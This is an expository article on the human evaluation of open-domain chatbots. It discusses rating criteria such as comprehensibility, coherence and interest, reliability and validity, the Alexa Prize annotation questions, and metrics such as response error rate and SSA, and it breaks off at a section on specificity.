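# Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Chatbots: The Criteria and the Reliability of Small Panels

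## How people are asked to judge a chatbot's conversation

An open-domain dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses on any subject. Such programs go back to ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Unlike task-oriented systems, which find a train or book a table, a chatbot has no fixed task to complete, so its developers mostly learn how good it is by asking people to judge it after talking to it or reading others' conversations with it.

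A criterion is a quality that developers ask about, such as whether the responses are comprehensible or interesting. To score a criterion, they need an exact question, a scale for the answers and instructions for the judges, together called its operationalisation. There is no standard set of criteria or operationalisations. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 papers on open-domain systems and found 21 differently worded criteria, 11 of which appeared in only one paper.

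### Why chat has no success test

A task-oriented system either does its job or fails. In *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, Walker, Litman and colleagues use the example of a caller who wants an evening train from Torino to Milano. The call has to settle the city of departure, the city of arrival, the part of the day and the time of the train. An evaluator writes down the right values in advance (Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m.) and compares them with what the caller and the system settled on. One system confirms every detail and needs 23 utterances, while another needs 10, but both calls count as successes because they end with the same four values. Walker and colleagues also take account of the length of a call and the caller's satisfaction, but an evaluator can check whether the caller got the right train without relying on anyone's opinion.

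A chat about a film has no equivalent of those four values. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot what it thinks of Barack Obama, a question with hundreds of distinct and reasonable replies. The length of a conversation doesn't show whether it went well either, because people may keep talking because they enjoy it or because they have to repeat themselves.

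In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) rejected the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, as a way to evaluate chatbots for three reasons. The test has the judge try to expose the machine, when the goal is a good conversation. It rewards replies that are plausible but nearly empty. A program with a great store of knowledge may also be good to talk to even if it doesn't talk like a person.

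For a time researchers borrowed automatic scores from machine translation and summarisation. These compare the system's reply with a reference reply, usually the one a person gave at that point in a recorded conversation. The best known, BLEU, counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, combines the counts for sequences of different lengths, and penalises replies that are too short. This works tolerably in translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but two good replies in a conversation often share none. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a friend who suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something more active. A chatbot's reply that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing gets a BLEU score of 0,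 although it is also sensible.

Liu and colleagues then measured how well such scores match human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate each reply was to its context. The volunteers rated 100 replies to casual Twitter exchanges and 100 to requests for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest. On the Twitter replies, the best automatic score, a version of BLEU, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On the Ubuntu replies, no score correlated significantly with the human ratings. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

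Scores that compare word meanings, using numerical representations learned from text, did no better. In one of the Twitter exchanges, a user says they have never felt so sad and offers to tell a friend the long story. These scores gave high marks to a reply in which the friend is "just so happy for you", but the volunteers did not. Having more reference replies helps somewhat, but collecting and rating several good ones for every context is seldom practical.

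*Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) describes human trials as the standard for all dialogue research. Language models have since taken over part of the judging, but researchers still check the models' scores against people's. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), for example, participants finish a conversation and rate its factual accuracy, its comprehensibility and their own satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers compare a language model's scores with these ratings.

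### The choices behind a rating

Developers who use human judges must decide whom to ask, how much of the conversation to ask about, and in what form to ask. A short invented exchange illustrates the options. Maria tells a chatbot that she has just returned from a week in Lisbon, and it replies that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. She says that she ate far too many custard tarts. The chatbot answers that monks in Belém used to make them with the yolks left over from starching their clothes with egg whites, and asks whether she went to the old bakery there. She says that she did, and that she queued for an hour. The chatbot replies, "Do you like travelling?"

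Maria can rate this conversation herself (a participant rating), or someone else can read it afterwards and rate it (a third-party rating). Maria knows what she meant and whether she was bored. A reader has to guess at both, but many readers can rate the same conversation, and they can rate it again next year alongside a newer system's. Finch and Choi found that researchers mostly used third-party ratings, the cheaper method: 16 of the 20 papers they reviewed used them, and only 2 used participant ratings. In the usual third-party set-up, the system supplies only the last line of a conversation between two people. Judges can't tell whether the system repeats or contradicts itself, because they see only one of its responses.

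Some researchers ask people reading a conversation to imagine being the participant. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) tests this method on 200 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Crowd workers read each conversation, took the viewpoint of the person looking for a film, and rated 18 statements about the conversation from 1 to 5. These conversations have more of a purpose than open-domain chat, but raters face the same difficulty in judging another person's experience.

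Researchers must next decide whether people will rate each response or the whole conversation. Turn-level ratings score each response separately, so Maria's chatbot might get a poor mark, a good one and a poor one. A conversation-level rating scores the whole exchange once. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes the advantages of each. Turn-level ratings draw attention to small differences and show where a fault occurred. Conversation-level ratings can capture qualities that emerge only over several turns, including faults such as repetition. A single rating at the end also depends on memory, however. Psychologists have long known that people give extra weight to what came first and, if they judge immediately, even more to what came last. If Maria gives up after "Do you like travelling?", that question may affect her rating more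 than the story about the monks.

Then there is the form of the answer. Suppose that the criterion is interest.

With a yes/no question, the judge decides whether a response is interesting, and the system's score is the share of responses that got a "yes". With a Likert item, the judge reads a statement, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", and picks one of several steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement, commonly numbered 1 to 5. The wording of that statement comes from *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), which used it with a continuous scale, a line from 0 to 100 labelled only at its ends.

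Ji and colleagues chose the continuous scale partly because it lets them correct for severe and lenient judges. They subtract each judge's average from that judge's ratings, then divide by the judge's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If a severe judge gives three chatbots 20, 40 and 60, and a lenient one gives them 60, 80 and 100, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1, because both judges saw the same differences between the chatbots. The correction needs several ratings from each judge, so it can't be used when each judge rates only one conversation with one system.

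In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses or two conversations from different systems and says which is more interesting, rather than scoring each one. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for this method because judges who give scores must apply the same standard from the first conversation to the last, which they don't need to do when choosing between two. The result is relative, however, so a chatbot may win 70% of its comparisons because the other system was dull.

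These choices can be combined. Smith and colleagues had the same crowd workers mark each response as they chatted and then rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5. They also ran pairwise comparisons of both single responses and whole conversations. No method was best in every case. The answer format also affects how consistent the ratings are. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that continuous scales produced more consistent ratings than Likert items.

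### Reliability and validity

Judges cannot observe how interesting or coherent a conversation is the way they can count its words. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), treat such qualities as theoretical constructs, abstractions that nobody can measure directly. Researchers can only infer them from what they observe and from assumptions about how the two are connected. A tick on a rating form is one such observation, and it can fail as a measure in two separate ways.

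A rating may lack reliability, which is the degree to which repeating the measurement, with the same or other judges, gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, uses the test-retest form of reliability, which is the stability of scores over time. Agreement, the similarity between different judges' ratings of the same response, is further evidence of reliability. A rating may also lack validity, which is how well it measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines validity as the degree to which differences in the scores correspond to differences in that quality.

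A rating can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a developer wants to know how interesting a chatbot's responses are and, to make the judges' work easy, tells them to answer "yes" whenever a response states a fact. Every judge will say "yes" to the remark that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, and will do so again a month later, so the reliability is virtually perfect. But the remark won't interest someone who has just spent a week there, and a chatbot that recited the capitals of the world would get full marks.

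More ratings help with only one of these problems. Ji and colleagues point out that random errors in individual ratings go in both directions and largely cancel in the average of many ratings. The rule about facts causes an error that always goes in the same direction, so more ratings would not remove it. Smith and colleagues describe earlier researchers who tried several phrasings of their questions and kept those on which judges agreed most. That is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but used alone it would also favour the rule about facts.

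Clearer instructions or more judges may be enough to fix an unreliable measure, since the idea behind it may be sound, but an invalid measure needs a different question. Validity is a matter of degree, and no single figure establishes it. The evidence includes whether the question covers everything that matters about the quality, whether the answers correlate with other measures of that quality, and whether they predict something observable, such as whether people return to the chatbot.

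### The Alexa Prize and its four questions

One set of questions that has long been used in this field comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon announced in September 2016, offering 2.5 million dollars. Sixteen university teams set out to build chatbots, which Amazon called socialbots, that could talk coherently and engagingly with people for 20 minutes about subjects such as sport, politics and entertainment. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat", and Amazon would connect them to one of the competing systems at random without telling them which. Ram and colleagues report that users had spent more than 40,000 hours in these conversations by November 2017.

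At the end, Alexa asked users to answer the question "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with one to five stars. This is a participant rating at conversation level, which Venkatesh and colleagues stress was unusual because most earlier evaluations of non-task-oriented conversation had relied on separate raters. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. The largest possible value on this scale is 2, which occurs when half the users give one star and half give five. For the 2018 final, Amazon used third-party ratings instead. One person talked to the chatbot while three judges listened. The conversation stopped when a majority of the judges wanted it to, and the judges then gave the star ratings.

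Star ratings can rank the competitors, but a team whose chatbot gets two stars does not learn which response put the user off. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) wanted a program that would score every response for coherence and engagement, so that a chatbot could choose the best of several candidates. To train it, they drew more than 15,000 conversations at random from the competition, with about 160,000 turns, and had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judge the chatbot's response at each turn. The judges saw the conversation only up to that point. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018), who describe the same annotation in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, report that Amazon gave the judges definitions and examples and trained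 them for the work.

Yi and colleagues found that asking judges directly how coherent and engaging each response was took too long. They could collect answers much faster with yes/no questions, and they settled on four. The first two are proxies for coherence and the last two for engagement.

| Statement | What a "yes" means | Stands in for | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system response is comprehensible | The response makes sense in relation to what the user said, and its syntax is correct | Coherence | 80% |
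| The system response is on topic | The response is on the same topic as the user's utterance, or relevant to it | Coherence | 45% |
| The system response is interesting | The response contains information that is both new and relevant | Engagement | 16% |
| I want to continue the conversation | Given the response and the state of the conversation, there is a natural way to go on | Engagement | 71% |

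The definitions included examples. If a user asks about a Los Angeles Dodgers baseball player, a response that mentions the team is on topic, and one that answers the question and adds something else about the player is interesting. Asking a question about the current subject is one natural way for the chatbot to continue the conversation.

In Maria's conversation, judges would probably rate the remark about the capital of Portugal as comprehensible and on topic, but not interesting. The story of the monks should get a "yes" on all four statements. "Do you like travelling?" is harder to judge. It is good English and loosely on the subject, but it doesn't respond to what she has just said, so judges could differ over whether it makes sense as a reply. They might still say "yes" to the fourth statement, because a question is easy to answer.

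The chatbots of 2017 were far weaker than those of 2026, so the shares of "yes" answers are useful here for comparing the questions. Of the two stand-ins for engagement, 71% of responses left the judge willing to continue, but only 16% were interesting, so at least 55% of all responses must have got a "yes" for the first and a "no" for the second. Similarly, at least 35% were comprehensible but off topic. A developer therefore could not substitute one question in either pair for the other. The conversations themselves may also have affected the answers. In the competition, the average user utterance was under four words long and the average response about 23. When a user has said only "cool" or "movies", a judge has little evidence of what the topic was.

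Yi and colleagues also tested fairly indirectly whether their four yes/no questions could stand in for questions about coherence and engagement. They had judges rate 2,000 responses from 1 to 5 for coherence and engagement taken together, then compared these ratings with their trained program's scores on each of the four criteria. The correlations ran from 0.2 to 0.4. The program only imitated the judges' yes/no answers, and imperfectly, so the low correlations could come from the program as easily as from the questions. When the researchers later compared their improved chatbot with the old one, they again asked people to rate coherence and engagement directly, on a scale from 1 to 5.

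Khatri and colleagues list five turn-level measures instead of four. The fifth is response incorrectness, which judges mark when a response is irrelevant or inappropriate. The researchers reasoned that in open conversation it is hard to say what a correct response would be but fairly easy to recognise a bad one. Judges marked 44% of responses as incorrect and 45% as on topic. At least 11% received neither mark, so the two measures are not simply opposites.

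Other researchers reused the four questions but changed how they were asked. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023), also from Amazon, kept the yes/no form and had two people judge each response. *SpeakEasy* (Jeon, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), a course project by five students at Emory University, made larger changes. The students built a chatbot for practising small talk and had ten peers who had talked to it answer the four questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Crowd workers had earlier judged each of 160,000 turns, for many competing systems, while *SpeakEasy* collected ten ratings per question for one system, all from people in the developers' own circle. Interpreting these ratings requires knowing what the four questions measure and how much ten judges of this kind can show.

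## Comprehensibility and coherence: whether a response can be understood and whether it fits

A chatbot's response may be hard to understand, or it may be clear but unrelated to what the user said. Yi and colleagues treat both as failures of coherence. Other researchers use "coherence" for something narrower or different, and they use "fluency" just as loosely. A score for either is hard to interpret without the judges' instructions.

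### Form, meaning, relevance and consistency

Researchers who ask whether a response "makes sense" may be asking whether it is grammatical, whether the user can understand it, whether it is relevant to the last thing the user said, or whether it fits the conversation as a whole. A response fits the conversation if it doesn't contradict what came before and the user can follow any change of topic.

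Suppose Maria, still talking about Lisbon, asks the chatbot whether it likes custard tarts. She mentioned at the start that her sister was getting a puppy, and the chatbot has told her that it doesn't like sweet things. The first four replies below are possible answers to her question. The last comes a little later, after she has said, "Anyway, that was Lisbon."

| Reply | Grammatical sentence | Understandable | Fits the last utterance | Fits the conversation |
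|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not really." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The yolk is queuing for its own Tuesday." | Yes | No | Hard to say | Hard to say |
| "The Nile flows north into the Mediterranean." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, I love anything sweet." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Has your sister got her puppy yet?" | Yes | Yes | Not on the same topic | Yes |

*Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020) points out that conversation is compact and untidy, so a response can be understandable without being grammatically correct. One of its examples is "Not really". A judge who marked this down for lacking a verb would be penalising the chatbot for a normal way of speaking.

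Contradiction is the easiest fault to miss when the judge sees only one response, and it may be one of the more damaging. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* reports a 2023 user study of task-oriented systems that coded irrelevance, self-contradiction and poor fluency as separate errors. The researchers considered self-contradiction severe because it confused users and made them doubt the system.

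Yi and colleagues' judges could see the earlier conversation, so they could have noticed a contradiction, but they had no obvious way to record it. "Yes, I love anything sweet" is comprehensible and on topic even if it contradicts an earlier response. At most, a judge put off by the contradiction might have said "no" to continuing the conversation.

### What "comprehensible" covers

Yi and colleagues define a "comprehensible" response as one that has correct syntax and makes sense in relation to the user's utterance. This definition covers form, meaning and much of relevance. Read strictly, it rules out "Not really" for its syntax and the sentence about the Nile for its irrelevance, and the Nile sentence also fails "on topic" for the same reason. A developer who sees a "no" for comprehensibility can't tell whether the chatbot needs better grammar or a better understanding of the user.

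The judges probably didn't read the definition so strictly, since they marked at least a third of all responses as comprehensible but off topic. Many judges seem to have taken "comprehensible" in its everyday sense and said "yes" to clear sentences about the wrong thing. A judge who is given the statement without the definition can only use the everyday sense. Some of the off-topic responses may have made sense as the next remark, like the question about the puppy, but chatbots in 2017 were unlikely to change the subject that well so often. The totals alone can't show how many responses were of each kind.

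These properties can be rated separately. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and instructs it not to lower a response's fluency score for being off topic, false or too casual. Relevance has a separate score. Under these rules, the sentence about the Nile would score very well for fluency. *DecoupledESC* (2025), which concerns emotional support, also has a language model rate fluency, but defines it as natural, coherent and comprehensible expression. The lowest mark is for text that is incoherent or hard to understand, with faults of grammar or logic. The sentence about the Nile might get any mark on that scale, depending on how the judge interprets "coherent".

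"Coherence" is even less settled. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OPENLGAUGE*, note that in dialogue it refers to a response's fit with the preceding conversation, and in summarisation to the internal order of the summary. They treat these as separate qualities. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) applies the second sense to chatbots. The judge rates how logically the response's ideas progress without seeing the user's request, so a well-organised essay on the Nile would get full marks whatever Maria had asked.

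Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, use "coherence" mainly to mean consistency. In their example of an incoherent dialogue, a speaker says they are flying to London for the first time and later says they have been there before. Under that definition, "Yes, I love anything sweet" makes the conversation incoherent, although it passes both questions Yi and colleagues use to assess coherence.

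### Whether understanding comes first

Phy and colleagues arrange the qualities of a response in layers. A response must first be understandable, and then make sense in its context, which they call sensibleness, a term from earlier work on the chatbot Meena. Likability counts only once a response meets both conditions, and it means whatever extra quality the task requires, such as specific detail or empathy. If someone calls "Dinner's ready!", the replies "10 minutes", "Okay" and "It smells good already" are all sensible, but the last is more likable because it also compliments the food.

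The argument for this order is that a judge who can't tell what a response means will struggle to tell whether it suits the context, and that interesting detail is of no use if it is off topic. Failure at one layer should therefore cancel the credit for the layers above it. Phy and colleagues express this as a formula:

score = a₁U + a₂US + a₃USL

U, S and L are the marks for understandability, sensibleness and likability, each between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, and with likability taken to mean specific detail, "Okay" gets 1 for U, 1 for S and 0 for L, and scores 2/3. "It smells good already" scores 1. The sentence about the Nile is understandable and specific but makes no sense as a reply to "Dinner's ready!", so it scores only 1/3. A plain average of the three marks would have given it 2/3, the same as "Okay".

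In practice they used a simpler version, a₁U + a₂S + a₃SL, because they wanted programs to supply the marks. Under the full formula, a program that wrongly gave a response 0 for understandability would have reduced its whole score to 0. They also assumed that an incomprehensible response would rarely be marked sensible. Yi and colleagues, by contrast, allowed any combination of answers to their four questions. They mention that a response could be on topic and interesting but not comprehensible, and the full formula would give such a response 0.

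To see whether people weigh the qualities in this way, Phy and colleagues had four volunteers rate 250 responses. There were five responses for each of 50 contexts, four written by programs and one by a person. The volunteers said whether each response was understandable, made sense in context and had some detail, then gave it an overall mark from 0 to 3 by their own standards. Sensibleness influenced the overall mark most. Detail hardly raised the mark of a response that made no sense in context, while sensible but vague responses scored higher.

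That supports putting sensibleness before likability. The case for making understandability the bottom layer is weaker, since understandable responses that made no sense in context got overall marks almost as low as incomprehensible ones. Phy and colleagues attribute this to the lack of instructions for the overall mark, but the volunteers may have thought the two kinds of response were equally bad. Combining the layers also added little when programs supplied the marks. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the volunteers' overall marks, against 0.69 for the program that scored sensibleness alone.

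The order itself also poses a difficulty. "10 minutes" on its own is just a length of time, but after "Dinner's ready!" it means that the speaker will come in ten minutes, so the listener needs the context to understand it. Phy and colleagues told the volunteers to judge understandability without regard to context. This is easy enough for the sentence about the Nile, but harder for the clipped replies that their definition is supposed to allow.

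People in a conversation can also deal with a failure of understanding as it happens. *CoPrUS* (2024) describes a 2003 scheme by Paek, which assumes that speakers need to establish that they have understood each other. They must reach four levels in order, and trouble at the lower levels leads them to attempt a repair. Maria can ask what the chatbot meant by the yolk's Tuesday and perhaps get a sensible explanation. Someone who rates the response afterwards can't ask, and may record a complete failure where Maria lost only a few seconds.

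Comprehensibility also depends on the listener, so a rating of it partly reflects who gave it. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) had six students of Japanese, mostly beginners, talk to several versions of a chatbot. The students heard and read each response, highlighted the words they didn't understand, and said whether they had grasped the overall meaning. They understood 39.4% of the responses when the chatbot was simply instructed to keep to their level, and 83.3% when a second program also steered the wording towards easier Japanese. They rated only about 36 responses from each version, but the gap is wide, and a fluent speaker would presumably have understood nearly all of the responses.

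### Counting incoherent responses

Venkatesh and colleagues define a coherent response as comprehensible and relevant to the user's request. If a user asks what the chatbot thinks about the Mars Mission, it should talk about the mission or about space exploration more broadly. A response that mentions space exploration without quite giving an opinion, or that drifts into politics, is only weakly coherent, a grade between coherent and incoherent.

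To compare chatbots, they had annotators mark hundreds of thousands of randomly selected exchanges for incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate responses, and calculated a response error rate:

response error rate = number of incoherent responses ÷ total number of utterances

If annotators check 200 of a chatbot's responses and find 30 irrelevant, 8 incorrect and 2 inappropriate, the error rate is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.20. If another 30 are weakly coherent and the annotators count those too, the rate rises to 0.35. The formula treats each response as either an error or not, so the rate depends heavily on how annotators classify borderline responses. It also depends on which utterances are included in the total. If the users' 200 utterances are included, the first rate falls to 0.10. Two error rates are comparable only if the researchers counted both errors and utterances in the same way.

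The rate covers more than fit, since a wrong answer to Maria's question about the bakery's opening hours would count as incoherent even if it were clear and relevant. Including such errors makes the rate a better summary of what annoys users, but less useful for working out what to fix.

Chatbots with higher error rates got lower ratings from Alexa users, with a correlation of −0.88. The correlation is strong, but it is based on one error rate and one average rating for each of at most sixteen chatbots. The weaker chatbots may also have had other faults that users disliked. A developer can't use the correlation to predict how much one irrelevant response will lower the rating of a particular conversation.

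### Conversational depth and changes of topic

An error rate treats each response separately, so Venkatesh and colleagues also measured conversational depth, the average number of consecutive turns in the same topical domain. A program assigned every utterance to one of 26 domains, such as sport or politics.

If a conversation has four turns about travel, then six about food and two about sport, the runs are 4, 6 and 2 turns long, so the depth is 12 ÷ 3, or 4. The program chose the right domain 82.4% of the time, and its mistakes can change the depth considerably. If it labels the fourth food turn as music, the run of six splits into runs of 3, 1 and 2, and the depth falls to 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4, even though the conversation is unchanged.

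Depth correlated at 0.73 with users' ratings and at 0.80 with the ratings of people Amazon had recruited to judge how engaging the chatbots were. Venkatesh and colleagues infer that deeper conversations tend to earn better ratings. But enjoyment could instead produce the depth, since people are likely to stay on a subject they are enjoying. Six turns of good talk about food would also have the same depth as one question about food asked six times. And because the domains are so broad, a jump from football to chess may count as staying on topic.

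A chatbot can make a mistake by staying on topic. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Party Conversational Systems* (2017) takes from an earlier taxonomy the "topic switch error", in which the user changes the subject and the system carries on with the old one. If the conversation has been about Belém and Maria says that she starts a new job on Monday, the chatbot makes this error by ignoring her news and telling her more about Belém. The same list includes the opposite error, in which the system changes topic because of a single word. For example, Maria says that she queued for an hour, and the chatbot explains how computers manage print queues.

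So a judge who has to say whether a response is "on topic" needs to know which topic. Yi and colleagues' definition refers to the user's latest utterance. It penalizes the chatbot that keeps talking about Belém, but it also penalizes the question about the puppy, which is considerate once Maria has finished talking about Lisbon. Subjects run out, and a chatbot that never starts a new one leaves that to the user. It might be fairer to ask whether the user could see why the chatbot said this at this point.

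Variety was less closely related to users' ratings than depth was. Venkatesh and colleagues expected a narrow range of topics to frustrate some users, but their measure of how widely a chatbot's conversations ranged across domains correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.24), and the correlation was not statistically significant. With so few systems, this doesn't show that users were indifferent to variety. Neither measure detects whether a chatbot changes topic at the right time within a conversation.

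### Scores near the top of the scale

In the Alexa Prize annotations, one response in five failed the comprehensibility question. Such failures are now rare in English text, so nearly all systems score too close to the maximum for the question to distinguish them (a ceiling effect).

Mendonça and colleagues' 2024 experiment shows the effect in a small group of human judges. Three members of their own laboratory read 100 short dialogues in which GPT-3.5 had written both sides. None of them found any faults of fluency, though they did find some of coherence and common sense. The researchers couldn't calculate a correlation to measure how well the three agreed on fluency, because the ratings didn't vary. Three colleagues might overlook rare grammatical errors, but a fault that none of them notices in 100 dialogues is unlikely to help much in ranking chatbots.

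Language models acting as judges have recently given scores that are just as high. In *HiCAP* (2026), three such judges gave generated dialogues an average of 98.4% for fluency and 98.2% for coherence. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) reports coherence scores between 2.98 and 3.00 for English dialogues, at the top of the scale.

The ceiling for coherence may partly reflect lenient judges, since a judge who misses contradictions will rate a dialogue as highly coherent. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compares a language model's ratings with people's on 360 dialogues with coding agents. Agreement was 0.70 for naturalness but only 0.51 for coherence, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Coherence scored lower in part because judging it requires following the logic of a whole dialogue. These dialogues are not open-domain, but long open-domain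 chats pose the same difficulty.

The ceiling also doesn't extend to every language. In *Cross-Lingual Stability*, people who rated generated Estonian dialogues found 84% of them coherent, but gave them an average of only 2.1 out of 3 for fluency. They complained of an overly formal tone and of phrases that seemed translated from English. In *MEDAL* (2025), Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso examined eight openly available models in six languages, using GPT-4.1 to label responses as uninterpretable, incoherent or irrelevant, among other faults. Qwen models produced uninterpretable responses particularly in German, and many of these contained Chinese or English words. The models are no longer current, but the results show why a good score in English can't be assumed to hold in German.

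When nearly all responses are rated comprehensible, asking about comprehensibility can still detect a broken system, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones. If 1% of one chatbot's responses are incomprehensible and 2% of another's are, a judge who reads 100 responses from each could easily see more failures from the better chatbot. Asking about contradictions over a long conversation, or whether a change of topic was welcome, is more likely to reveal differences.

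### When the conversation is spoken

Speech adds failures that a transcript can hide. Suppose Maria asks about Belém, but the system transcribes it as "Berlin" and replies with a remark about the Berlin Wall. If evaluators read the system's own transcript, they will see a question about Berlin and a relevant response, but Maria will find the response irrelevant.

Users now seem to complain less about such mishearing than about the way systems talk. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) collected ratings from 776 people who each spoke with one of seven systems for ten minutes. On a scale from 1 to 6, the best system scored 5.37 for how well it understood the user and 4.37 for naturalness, and the other six also scored higher on understanding than on naturalness. Of the users' written complaints, 42.8% concerned robotic speech and 8.7% concerned poor recognition. However, only a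 fifth of the conversations were free chat, and all the participants were native English speakers from the United States.

The user may also mishear the system. Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026), in *F-Actor*, built an experimental model that generates text alongside its speech, then transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser and compared the two. The word error rate ranged from about 7% to 33% across versions of the model. The recogniser caused some of these errors, since the rate was 4.5% even for the reference recordings. But the model also mispronounced some rare words that it had generated correctly as text, so the response would have been clearer to read than to hear.

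Timing can change what a response means. If Maria asks a chatbot whether it likes custard tarts, "Not really" is a good answer, but if it arrives after she has asked whether she should visit Porto, it seems to answer that question instead. Researchers therefore measure timing separately from content. *SPEARBench* (2026) measures the delay between the end of a spoken question and the start of the answer, and uses speech recognisers to estimate intelligibility. One of the tests in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) records how often a system starts talking when the user has only paused, and how often when the user has finished. After the user interrupts, a language model also rates the relevance of the system's response from 0 to 5.

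*DuplexGen* (2026) makes the same separation for human judges, who rate how naturally the assistant takes its turns in spoken dialogues and are told to ignore the content and the voice quality. Without such instructions, a judge rating whether a spoken response was comprehensible must decide alone whether a mumbled word or a late reply counts against it.

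## Interest: whether a response offers the listener something

A response can make sense and stay on topic but still be useless to the listener, as when Maria is told that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. Yi and colleagues defined interest as new and relevant information, which their judges found in only 16% of responses. Other researchers have asked whether a reply is specific to the conversation, is informative, or would catch someone's attention, or whether the user felt engaged. The same reply can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

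### Replies that fit almost anything

"I don't know" is a reasonable answer to nearly any question, and "sounds good" to nearly any plan. Yi and colleagues explain that chatbots of the late 2010s often produced such replies because developers trained them to make the replies in recorded conversations as probable as possible. In those recordings, a stock phrase follows thousands of different remarks, while a good reply about custard tarts follows very few, so the stock phrase was usually the safer guess. Judges who ask only whether a reply makes sense also reward stock phrases.

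Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, showed that a chatbot's replies can make sense while offering the listener little. Their example was GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges marked 70% of its replies as sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that was plainly better at conversation. The researchers, who were building a chatbot called Meena at Google, wanted a score that would rank DialoGPT above GenericBot.

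They had crowd workers judge whether each response made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was also specific to that context. Workers were told to answer no to the first question if anything seemed off, including a factual error. A response that did not make sense was automatically counted as not specific. In the researchers' example, someone says "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks, but a reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is.

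Sensibleness is the share of responses that pass the first question, and specificity is the share that pass both. The final score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the plain average of the two:

SSA = (sensibleness + specificity) ÷ 2

Suppose Maria says, "I ate far too many custard tarts in Lisbon," and three chatbots reply.

| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
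| "Sounds fun!" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Did you have them with cinnamon?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Custard tarts are a kind of fish." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one chatbot had given all three replies, its sensibleness would be 2/3, its specificity 1/3 and its SSA 50%. The remark about fish is about custard tarts, but it gets no credit for that because it is false. GenericBot's SSA is (70 + 0) ÷ 2, or 35%, since none of its replies were specific. DialoGPT, with 39% for specificity, has an SSA of 51%.

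The average corrects the order, but chatbots with different strengths can get the same score. A chatbot that always gives sensible but generic replies scores 50%, as does one that gives sensible and specific replies half the time and nonsense the other half. In Adiwardana and colleagues' study, two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%, though Mitsuku made sense more often (72% against 68%) and Cleverbot was specific more often (45% against 40%). A developer choosing between them would need the separate scores for sensibleness and specificity.

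A chatbot shouldn't aim for 100% specificity either. When people wrote the replies, judges found 94% to 97% of them sensible but only 69% to 75% specific. People also say "that's great" when they have nothing to add. Adiwardana and colleagues meant SSA to measure how human-like a chatbot is, and human-like conversation includes some generic replies. Specificity is only a rough proxy for interest.

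Later users of the score have also changed what "specific" means. *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (2021) reports an SSA evaluation of a question-answering chatbot in which three judges marked an answer as specific when it was close to the topic. "Covid-19 is a disease" could therefore count as a specific answer to a question about how to protect oneself from Covid-19. The chatbot's 60% for specificity is closer to a score for staying on topic, and it isn't comparable with Meena's.

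### From specific to interesting

A specific reply may add almost nothing. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later family of Google dialogue models, gives the example of a user who loves Eurovision. The reply "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is specific, unlike "Me too" alone, but the user learns hardly anything more from it.

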